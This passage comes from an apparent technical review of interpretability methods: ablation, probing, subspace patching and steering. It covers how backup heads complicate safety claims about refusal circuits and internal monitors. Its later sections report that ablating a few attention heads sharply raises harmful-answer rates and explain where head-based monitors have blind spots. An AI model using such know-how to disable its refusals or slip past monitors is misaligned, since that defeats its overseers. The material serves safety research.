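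The basic control is to measure the loss on ordinary text after the same ablation, as Lad and colleagues did with a million tokens from a general collection of text. If removing a layer ruins performance on a task but barely raises this loss, the model can still predict ordinary text. If the loss rises sharply, the drop on the task is weak evidence about the layer's role in that task. Nepal and colleagues checked that Qwen still wrote fluently without layer 23, which is encouraging, but its predictions could still have become less accurate.

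*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that deleting any single layer except the first barely increased perplexity, a measure derived from the loss, so general damage can be small. But a low loss doesn't prove that the damage is specific to the task, because most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict and the average can hide damage to a skill the model rarely needs. Testing the model on an unrelated task of similar length and difficulty provides a second check.

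Another control tests whether any disturbance of the same size would do as much harm. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) applies this control to an image model, changing a block's output by as much as the ablation did but in a way unrelated to what the block computes. One version kept the size of each change and altered only the signs. The researchers found that compensation depended on the content removed, not just on the size of the disturbance.

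Replacing a layer's attention output, rather than deleting the layer, can also limit general damage. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studies models that abandon their answer because of a cue in the prompt. The researchers replaced a layer's attention output at the answer position with its output on the same question without the cue. Across five models, doing this at the most effective layer in each removed an average of 51% of the behaviour before alignment training and 54% after it. The rest could come from other layers that carry the cue or from compensation later in the model.

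### Probing the residual stream

Probing avoids the need to find the right head or layer for a signal. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from the residual stream, such as whether a statement is true. It often has the form

score = w · h + b

where h is the residual stream vector at some position and layer, w is the direction the probe learns, and b is a constant. The score depends only on the sum h, so the probe doesn't need to know which heads produced the signal.

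In the invented five-head model, head D has a silent backup, E. If both write the same signal, a probe placed after them gives the same reading with or without D. The probe can therefore detect the signal despite the redundancy, but it can't attribute the signal to D or show that E would replace D if D were removed.

A probe also needs a baseline, because a flexible classifier can learn patterns that have little to do with the property. *Size-Matched Nulls* describes a common control, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and compare the two probes' accuracy. A probe that passes this control shows only that the information is present. Testing whether the model uses that information requires an intervention.

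### Patching a subspace of 73 dimensions

Subspace patching is one such intervention. It copies part of the residual stream from a clean run into a corrupted one. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1, the new vector is

h_patched = h_corrupted + UUᵀ(h_clean − h_corrupted)

UUᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the chosen subspace, and everything else stays as it was in the corrupted run.

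Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, used this to study how Llama-3-8B infers a task from examples. They gave the model 12 examples of one of 34 relations, such as countries and their capitals, then a new question. In the corrupted prompts, the examples showed no consistent relation. To choose the subspace, they measured how activations at layer 30 varied with the target outputs and kept the fewest directions that captured 98% of this relationship. That gave 68 to 73 of the 4,096 dimensions, depending on the run.

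| What they patched | Dimensions | Accuracy | Share of lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 40.0% | 0% |
| Whole vector | 4,096 | 65.5% | 98.1% |
| Chosen subspace | 73 | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| Everything outside the subspace | 4,023 | 40.0% | 0% |

With clean examples, accuracy was 66.0%. Less than 2% of the dimensions therefore carried most of the information that patching could restore.

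Tang and colleagues also copied the subspace's contents from a prompt with one relation into a prompt with another. The model then followed the inserted relation 58.8% of the time, compared with 2.5% without intervention. The rate was 2.3% for random subspaces of the same size and 3.3% for subspaces from an unrelated task, so the effect depends on which directions are copied, not just how many.

The whole vector recovered 19 percentage points more than the subspace, yet the remaining dimensions recovered nothing alone. The extra gain may require both parts together, as an AND gate requires both inputs. Accuracy could also miss a smaller effect, since it changes only when the model's top answer changes.

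However, layer 30 is close to the end of a 32-layer model, and Tang and colleagues used the target outputs to choose the subspace. The subspace may largely represent what kind of answer to give, after earlier layers have worked out the relation. The researchers explicitly don't claim to have recovered the full circuit.

Similar experiments are possible in larger models. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses subspace patching on several tasks in Llama-3.1 70B.

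*Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) describes a stricter test that keeps only a small subspace of the residual stream at a given layer and sets everything else to its average. The researchers search for the subspace that best preserves the model's predictions, then repeat the search with subspaces of different sizes. This shows how few dimensions can support a task at that layer, though the model may normally use more.

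#### When a subspace is misleading

Tang and colleagues warn that patching a subspace can change a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use that subspace. In a toy example, the residual stream has two entries. Later layers ignore the first, which differs by 1 between the clean and corrupted prompts, and respond to the second, which is the same on both.

Patching the whole vector changes only the first entry, so the output stays the same. Suppose a researcher instead patches only along the diagonal direction u = (1, 1)/√2. The vectors for the two prompts differ by (1, 0), which projects onto u as (0.5, 0.5). The patch therefore changes the second entry by 0.5, which changes the output. The direction appears to carry the relevant information, although the model never used it to distinguish these prompts.

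Comparing the result with that of patching the whole vector reveals this error. Tang and colleagues recovered almost all of the lost accuracy by patching the whole vector, so this simple version of the illusion is unlikely to explain their result.

### Steering and repair

Steering means adding a chosen direction v to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour:

h_steered = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. Researchers often obtain v by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another. As with probing, they don't need to know which heads normally write the direction. But later layers can still respond to the change.

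Ahmad and colleagues give a formula for this response. When they changed a signal's strength λ, the contribution of a later component was approximately

contribution = own + γλ

λ is 1 in the normal run, 0 when the signal favours neither answer, and −1 when the signal has the value it would have for the opposite answer. "Own" is what the component contributes when λ is 0, and γ measures how the component responds to the signal. For most of the responsive components, γ was negative, so they supported the original answer more as the signal for it weakened. They would therefore partly undo an attempt to steer the model towards the opposite answer. The response levelled off when λ went past −1.

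Patrawala and colleagues found a similar limit when they amplified a layer's output. The next layer's correction began to weaken once the output exceeded twice its normal size. They suggest this may be why earlier researchers had to amplify features to as much as ten times their highest normal value to steer models effectively. They haven't tested this explanation, and a model steered that strongly may reveal little about how it normally works. They propose steering along directions that the next layer doesn't correct.

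Later layers can also rebuild a direction that researchers remove. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) studies the part of the residual stream that appears only when a model combines two sets of learned changes. Erasing this part in early layers had almost no lasting effect on the output, while erasing it in later layers had a larger effect because fewer layers remained to rebuild it. A direction or head may therefore matter even if removing it barely changes the output. Researchers could keep a direction from returning by removing it again at every later layer, but they would then have to check for general damage, as they do after removing a layer.

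### The case for simple methods

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued for pragmatic interpretability, which means starting with a concrete problem and trying simple methods before attempting to explain a full circuit. Redundancy strengthens this argument. To explain a behaviour in terms of heads, a researcher has to find the working heads, their duplicates and their inactive backups, and may never know whether the list is complete. A probe needs labelled examples, but it can detect a signal whichever heads wrote it. Researchers can test the probe directly on new examples, while a circuit's faithfulness score depends on how they ablate the rest of the model.

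The main objection to working with directions is that a direction shows what the model represents but not how the model computed it. This matters when different computations use similar representations. In the banana example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "yes" and "no" answers differ mainly in which heads carry the features, so a probe for the features would miss the difference.

Knowing how a model computes something can also help predict when it will fail. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that long lists would mislead their sparse model because they knew its bracket circuit worked by averaging. A probe could have shown that the model represents how deeply lists are nested, but not why length would distort this. Someone using only the probe could still have found the problem, but only if they had thought to test long lists. This may not matter for a monitor that only has to detect a known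 signal in familiar kinds of text. It matters much more when the text is unfamiliar, because the probe may then fail without warning.

Researchers can also use a direction to improve the analysis of heads. After ablating a head, they can measure the signal along that direction immediately after the head's layer and again at the end of the model. If the signal drops and then recovers, the head was contributing to it and later layers restored it. Researchers can then test the heads in those later layers individually, with the first head still ablated.

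## Searching for safety-relevant mechanisms

Most circuits described so far produce harmless behaviours, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Researchers can use the same methods to support safety claims, for example that a model has no mechanism for deceiving its users. Missing a backup head matters more for some claims than for others.

### Four kinds of safety claim

| Claim | What a backup head can hide | Evidence that would help |
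|---|---|---|
| A mechanism exists | Part of the mechanism | An effect that appears under several ablation methods and not when other heads are ablated |
| No such mechanism exists | The whole mechanism | A search that has already found planted mechanisms with backups |
| Removing the mechanism removes the behaviour | The components that would restore the behaviour | A second search after the removal, and tests on new prompts |
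| Watching the mechanism gives warning | Cases where the behaviour occurs without the watched heads | Tests of the monitor after ablating the heads it watches |

Backup heads are most a problem for claims that a mechanism is absent or has been removed, because components the researcher failed to find could make those claims false. Claims that a mechanism exists are the least affected, since one convincing effect is enough to support them.

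### Showing that a mechanism exists

Research on safety-related heads mostly concerns how models refuse harmful requests. The best-known early result comes from Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*. They studied Llama-2-7b-chat, which has 1,024 heads. For each harmful request, they found the head whose ablation most changed the model's prediction, then generated an answer with that head ablated. The share of requests that received a harmful answer rose from 4% to 64%. In Vicuna-7b, a chat model built on the same base model, it rose from 27% to 55%. Ablating most other heads individually had a negligible effect.

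This looks like strong evidence that refusal depends on very few heads, but the result varies greatly with the ablation method. Zhou and colleagues used one method that makes a head weight all available positions equally and another that shrinks its output almost to zero. When they chose heads for a whole set of requests instead of for each request, the first method raised the share of harmful answers on one dataset by an average of 68 percentage points, while the second raised it by 2 points.

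The two methods also ranked different heads highest, so these figures may not describe the same heads. Even so, a head that attends equally to every position still writes to the residual stream, and its unusual output could pass misleading information to later components. Li and Janson call this kind of damage spoofing. The large effect therefore shows that changing a few heads can disrupt refusal, but not that refusal depends on them.

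Zhou and colleagues interpret the difference as evidence that these heads extract information about harmful content. They also suggest that redundancy may make some safety heads look unimportant. Applying mean and resample ablation to the same heads would help separate these explanations. General damage to the model is a less likely cause of the large effect, because ablating the safety heads barely changed its scores on five unrelated tasks. But ablating more than about three heads could make the model write nonsense.

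#### Circuits that refuse everything

*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked for refusal circuits in MLP neurons instead of attention heads. It studied three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that had not yet had safety training but already refused 16 to 48% of harmful requests. For each model, the researchers trained a mask to select neurons that would be enough on their own to produce refusals of harmful requests, and without which the model would comply.

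The selected circuits contained less than 1% of the neurons and refused every harmful request in a separate dataset. The full model refuses only 16% of these requests, so the circuits don't represent its behavior faithfully. The training objective also didn't reward answering harmless requests, so a circuit that refused everything would have scored equally well. The search may therefore have assembled a refusing network that the model doesn't normally use.

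The ablation results are better evidence. Removing the circuits from the full models raised the share of harmful answers from 33–48% to 88–91%, while removing the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect. The models therefore seem to need at least some of the selected neurons in order to refuse.

Yu and colleagues repeated the search independently on one version of Llama-3-8B, and the resulting circuits had an average overlap of only 0.26. Overlap here is the number of neurons that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. At 0.26, two circuits of equal size share about 41% of their neurons. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model implements refusal redundantly.

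That conclusion needs more evidence. If one circuit were a complete backup for another, the model should still refuse after losing either, but removing a single circuit from the pretrained models eliminated almost all refusals. Different searches may instead find different ways to break the same process. Researchers could find out whether the circuits found at that checkpoint can replace each other by removing one and testing whether another still works.

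### Showing that no mechanism exists

Ablation measures the loss of a behaviour, so it can't reveal much about a behaviour that never appears in the tests. Every head then has a measured effect of zero, even if the model could behave that way on other prompts. If the behaviour does appear, backup heads can still hide the effect of ablating the heads responsible.

How much we learn from an unsuccessful search depends on how often the method finds a mechanism that exists. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain harmful mechanism. If the search would find it 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 1%. If backup heads reduce the success rate to 20%, finding nothing lowers it only to about 8%.

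Researchers can estimate how often a search succeeds by training known mechanisms into copies of the model and checking how many of them the search finds. These planted mechanisms should have backups, or the estimate will be too optimistic. Even then, a real mechanism may be harder to find than the planted ones.

#### Weaker effects in larger models

Searching may also be harder in larger models. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) studied refusals of harmful requests and politically sensitive questions in four pairs of models. Each sensitive prompt had a similar but harmless counterpart. Frank measured how much less likely the model was to give the harmless prompt's answer when shown the sensitive prompt instead, then tested how much changing one head narrowed this gap.

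The table shows two kinds of change. Frank either weakened the part of a head's output associated with sensitive content or replaced the head's output with its output on the harmless prompt. The head with the strongest effect is not always the same for both.

| Models | Weakening: smaller model (nats per token) | Weakening: larger model (nats per token) | Replacing: smaller model (share of gap closed) | Replacing: larger model (share of gap closed) |
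|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2B and 9B | 1.015 | 0.129 | 8.4% | 1.9% |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8B, and Phi-4, 14B | 1.422 | 0.083 | 3.4% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3, 8B and 32B | 0.137 | 0.105 | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 72B | 0.906 | 0.016 | 2.4% | 1.3% |

Weakening the strongest head had less effect in the larger model of every pair, by a factor of 1.3 to 57. Replacing a head's output had less effect in three of the larger models but more in the fourth. These results don't show that backup grew, since one head is a smaller share of a larger model. But a researcher who keeps only heads whose effect exceeds a threshold chosen on a small model could miss the relevant heads in a large one.

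Frank replaced the outputs of only a few preselected heads, so the choice of candidates can also affect the result. In Llama-3.3-70B, two selection methods yielded different heads, which closed 1.3% and 2.0% of the gap.

### Showing that removal works

A researcher who finds the heads behind a harmful behaviour may want to disable them and claim that the model can no longer behave that way. Refusal is a useful test of such claims, even though we want models to keep it. Frank disabled groups of heads in Phi-4-mini and had people judge whether the model still refused harmful requests.

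| Heads disabled | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| One head thought to start the refusal process | 32 |
| Five heads in the same layer | 30 |
| Seven heads in a later layer | 30 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |
| A mixed group of 26 heads | 14 |

Someone who tested only the first head, or only one layer at a time, could easily conclude that these heads don't matter for refusal. Disabling all ten together clearly reduced refusals, though the model still refused about a quarter of the requests. With so few responses, the single-head result is also compatible with a drop of up to 15 percentage points. In Gemma-2-2B, disabling a group of heads reduced refusals only from 30 out of 30 to 29, according to automated scoring. Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, likewise found that zeroing up to 20 top-ranked safety heads in three models left refusals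 almost unchanged, although they ranked the heads by attention to the system prompt, not by causal effect.

#### Backup or shared work

These results don't necessarily mean that backup heads took over. Refusal is a yes-or-no outcome, so a model can lose part of its tendency to refuse and still refuse every time. Frank measured the direct effects of selected later heads after removing the head thought to start the process, which provides some evidence about what happened inside the models.

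In Qwen3-8B, five of the six later heads then contributed less to refusal, and one contributed more. That head's increase offset about 31% of the combined decrease in the other five. Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B also each had one later head that contributed more, while most of the others contributed less.

The increases could come from backup heads or from heads that suppressed refusal less after the removal. The decreases suggest that many later heads depend on the head Frank removed. Refusal may therefore survive mainly because other heads and MLPs were already contributing to it. The experiment covers too few later heads to show how much repair occurred in total.

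A group can also contain heads with opposite effects. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that a small fraction of heads in reasoning models works against refusal. Disabling both kinds together could hide the importance of each, which may be one reason Phi-4-mini refused more often without the 26 heads than without the ten.

#### Testing after the removal

To support a claim that disabling heads removed a behaviour, a researcher should keep those heads disabled and search again, as in conditional co-ablation. If the second search finds heads that can restore the behaviour, the researcher can disable them too and repeat the process. The final test should use prompts that were not used to choose the heads.

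General damage is a particular problem here because a model that writes nonsense also stops producing the harmful behaviour, so the removal would look successful for the wrong reason. The number of tests also matters. If a behaviour never appears in 50 independent tests, its true rate could still be almost 6% at the 95% confidence level, which may be far too high for a model that answers millions of requests.

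### Spreading a safeguard over more heads

Developers may want redundancy in a safeguard so that it still works when one part fails. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, tried to create it through training. They first estimated how concentrated refusal was in four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. To do this, they found a refusal direction r by subtracting the average residual stream on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. They then gave each head a score based on how much of its output o lay along that direction:

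score = |o · r| / ‖r‖

Disabling the highest-scoring heads for each prompt made harmful answers much more common. In one example, disabling 50 of the 1,024 heads in a Llama-3 model turned a refusal into a detailed harmful answer. Disabling around 200 heads made the models' output too short or incoherent to judge. At that point, 46% of one Qwen model's answers were vague statements that it didn't understand the request.

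Huang and colleagues found the important heads mainly in the middle and later layers, whereas Zhou and colleagues had found them mainly in early layers. The two studies may have found different steps of the same process, because a score based on a head's own output misses heads that act through other heads. Such a score also ignores the sign of that output, so heads that oppose refusal can rank highly.

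The researchers then trained the models to refuse 256 harmful requests while randomly disabling half of the heads. They left all heads active during training on harmless requests. After this training, harmful answers increased much more gradually as the researchers disabled more of the top-ranked heads.

The models also became more resistant to four published attacks. The share of harmful answers under these attacks fell from 38–100% to 0–21%. General ability changed little, and refusals of harmless requests did not consistently increase. However, the main comparison is with the original models, so some of the improvement may come from the extra refusal training rather than from disabling heads.

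#### Sturdier but harder to find

This training rewards the model for refusing no matter which half of its heads is active. It therefore encourages the kind of redundancy that makes ablating individual heads uninformative. A researcher could find smaller ablation effects after training than before and conclude that the safeguard has weakened, when it has become more robust.

A safety review that requires developers to identify the few heads responsible for refusal would favour the more fragile design, in which refusal depends on only those heads. It would be better to measure how refusal declines as more heads are disabled. Refusal may also be easier to track through a direction in the residual stream than through individual heads.

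Huang and colleagues did not test whether the additional heads always contribute or only do so when others are missing, so we don't know whether a researcher could find them in the intact model. Training with disabled heads could presumably spread an unwanted behaviour in the same way, making it harder to remove.

### Showing that a monitor gives warning

A monitor checks a model's internal activity for signs of a behaviour, ideally before the behaviour affects the output. If it relies on a particular head, it can miss the behaviour when the model produces it without that head. To test for this, a researcher can ablate the head on prompts that normally trigger the behaviour. If the behaviour continues, the model has another way to produce it, and the monitor could miss some cases. The test doesn't prove that the model uses this other way on ordinary prompts.

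A probe on the residual stream doesn't depend on any particular head, and some evidence supports this approach. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that middle-layer features related to harmful content stay substantially active even when refusal fails. A monitor might therefore detect a harmful request even when the model answers it.

A probe can recognise the content of a request without predicting the response, though. Frank describes probes that identified politically sensitive questions with 94 to 99% accuracy in four models, including on topics absent from the probe's training data. The models still responded very differently. Qwen2.5-7B gave propaganda in 94% of its answers, while GLM-4-9B gave accurate information in 88%. A probe that detects the topic could work equally well in both models and still not show whether the answer will be propaganda.

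The choice of test data can also make a probe look better than it is. Probes that Frank trained on arbitrary labels could reach 100% accuracy as well. Their accuracy fell to chance on a topic left out of training, and only this test separated them from the useful probes.

Frank also tested whether changes in an internal signal predicted changes in refusal when heads were disabled in Phi-4-mini. The correlation was 0.43 across all interventions. Within each intervention, it was −0.09, with a wide margin of error. The signal therefore helped distinguish stronger interventions from weaker ones, but there was no clear evidence that it predicted which individual requests the model would refuse.

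### Reusing a monitor on the next model

Even a reliable monitor may stop working when the developer trains a new version of the model, because the head it tracks may no longer do the same job. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested whether heads keep their roles when researchers retrain a model from a different random starting point.

The study compared 26 setups, which differed in depth, number of heads, training method and whether the model had MLP layers. It included 50 training runs of each setup with 2, 4 or 8 layers, and five of each 12-layer setup. The 12-layer models were the largest, at 124 million parameters, the same size as GPT-2 small.

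To compare heads, Bali and colleagues ran the models on the same 100 prompts and measured the cosine similarity of the heads' attention patterns. The stability of a head was

stability = average over retrained models of the highest similarity to any head in the same layer

Taking the highest similarity allows for the fact that a head can have the same role but a different number after retraining.

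In an 8-layer model, the average stability of heads fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again towards the end. The middle layers of deeper models were the least stable, and stability was lower on longer prompts. Unstable heads tended to matter more for the model's predictions in later layers, although the relationship was weak and noisy. A training method called AdamW, which limits the growth of the model's weights, made heads more stable in the deeper models without noticeably affecting performance.

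A stability of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of heads keep their roles. Attention weights can't be negative, so even unrelated heads usually have some similarity, and choosing the best match raises the score further. The measure also compares only where heads attend, not what they write, so two heads with nearly identical attention patterns could still do different jobs.

An old probe may not work on a new model, even though Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was more stable than the heads. Their measure of its stability doesn't change if all the directions rotate together. A retrained model could therefore represent the same information along different directions, and the probe would read the wrong one. The developer would still have to retrain the probe, though the same information may be easier to find than the same heads.

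#### New training and further training

This study tested new random starting points, not successive versions of one model. Heads may be more stable when the next version comes from further training of the same base model. Zhou and colleagues found considerable overlap between the safety heads of Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b, which share a base model. Llama-2-7b-chat also kept most of its ability to refuse when they replaced its attention parameters with the base model's, so its safety training seems to have relied largely on heads that already existed in the base model.

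Further training can gradually change a mechanism. Yu and colleagues tracked refusal circuits in Llama-3-8B during safety training, starting each search from the previous result. The overlap between circuits from neighbouring checkpoints fell from 0.98 at the start to 0.78 after 20 checkpoints. Some of this change may come from the search method rather than the model, because repeated searches on a single checkpoint can also give different results.

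The prospects are worse if the next version is a new and larger model. In all four of Frank's pairs, the head selected by replacing outputs was proportionally deeper in the larger model. In Gemma-2, for example, it was halfway through the smaller model and 90% of the way through the larger one. Venkatesh claims that grouped-query circuits are stable enough for monitoring, but he didn't compare successive versions of one model.

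A developer should therefore treat an old head-based monitor as a starting point, identify the relevant heads again in the new model, and repeat the tests for blind spots. The developer should also search again for backups, since a head could keep its role while a different head becomes its backup. Bali and colleagues compared only the intact models, so we can't tell from their results how often this happens.

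### Which units developers study

The experiments that counted refusals after disabling heads used open-weight models of at most 9 billion parameters. Frank tested models of up to 72 billion parameters, but in the largest ones he measured only changes in internal scores and in the probability of an answer. These studies therefore don't establish a safety claim about a current frontier model.

Anthropic's published research on Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closer, because it examines a production model. It explains refusals, such as the refusal of a request for password-stealing software, in terms of features. Kamath and colleagues did change the outputs and attention of individual heads in the same model, but in examples about a repeated name and the colour of a banana. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has argued for starting with simple methods, such as probes.

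Research papers like these don't show which units a developer examined before releasing a model, or whether the results affected the decision to release it. That information would most likely be in the model's system card, where the developer describes the model's risks and the tests it ran. A useful account would include which unit was examined, such as a head, feature or direction, whether the researchers changed it or only observed it, and, if they changed it, whether the rest of the model could respond to the change.

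These details matter even if the developer never ablates a head. Suppose a system card reports that suppressing a direction for deception left the model's behaviour unchanged. The direction may be irrelevant, or later layers may have restored the signal. Similarly, if researchers report finding no features for deception, the value of that result depends on how often the same search finds such features when they are known to exist.
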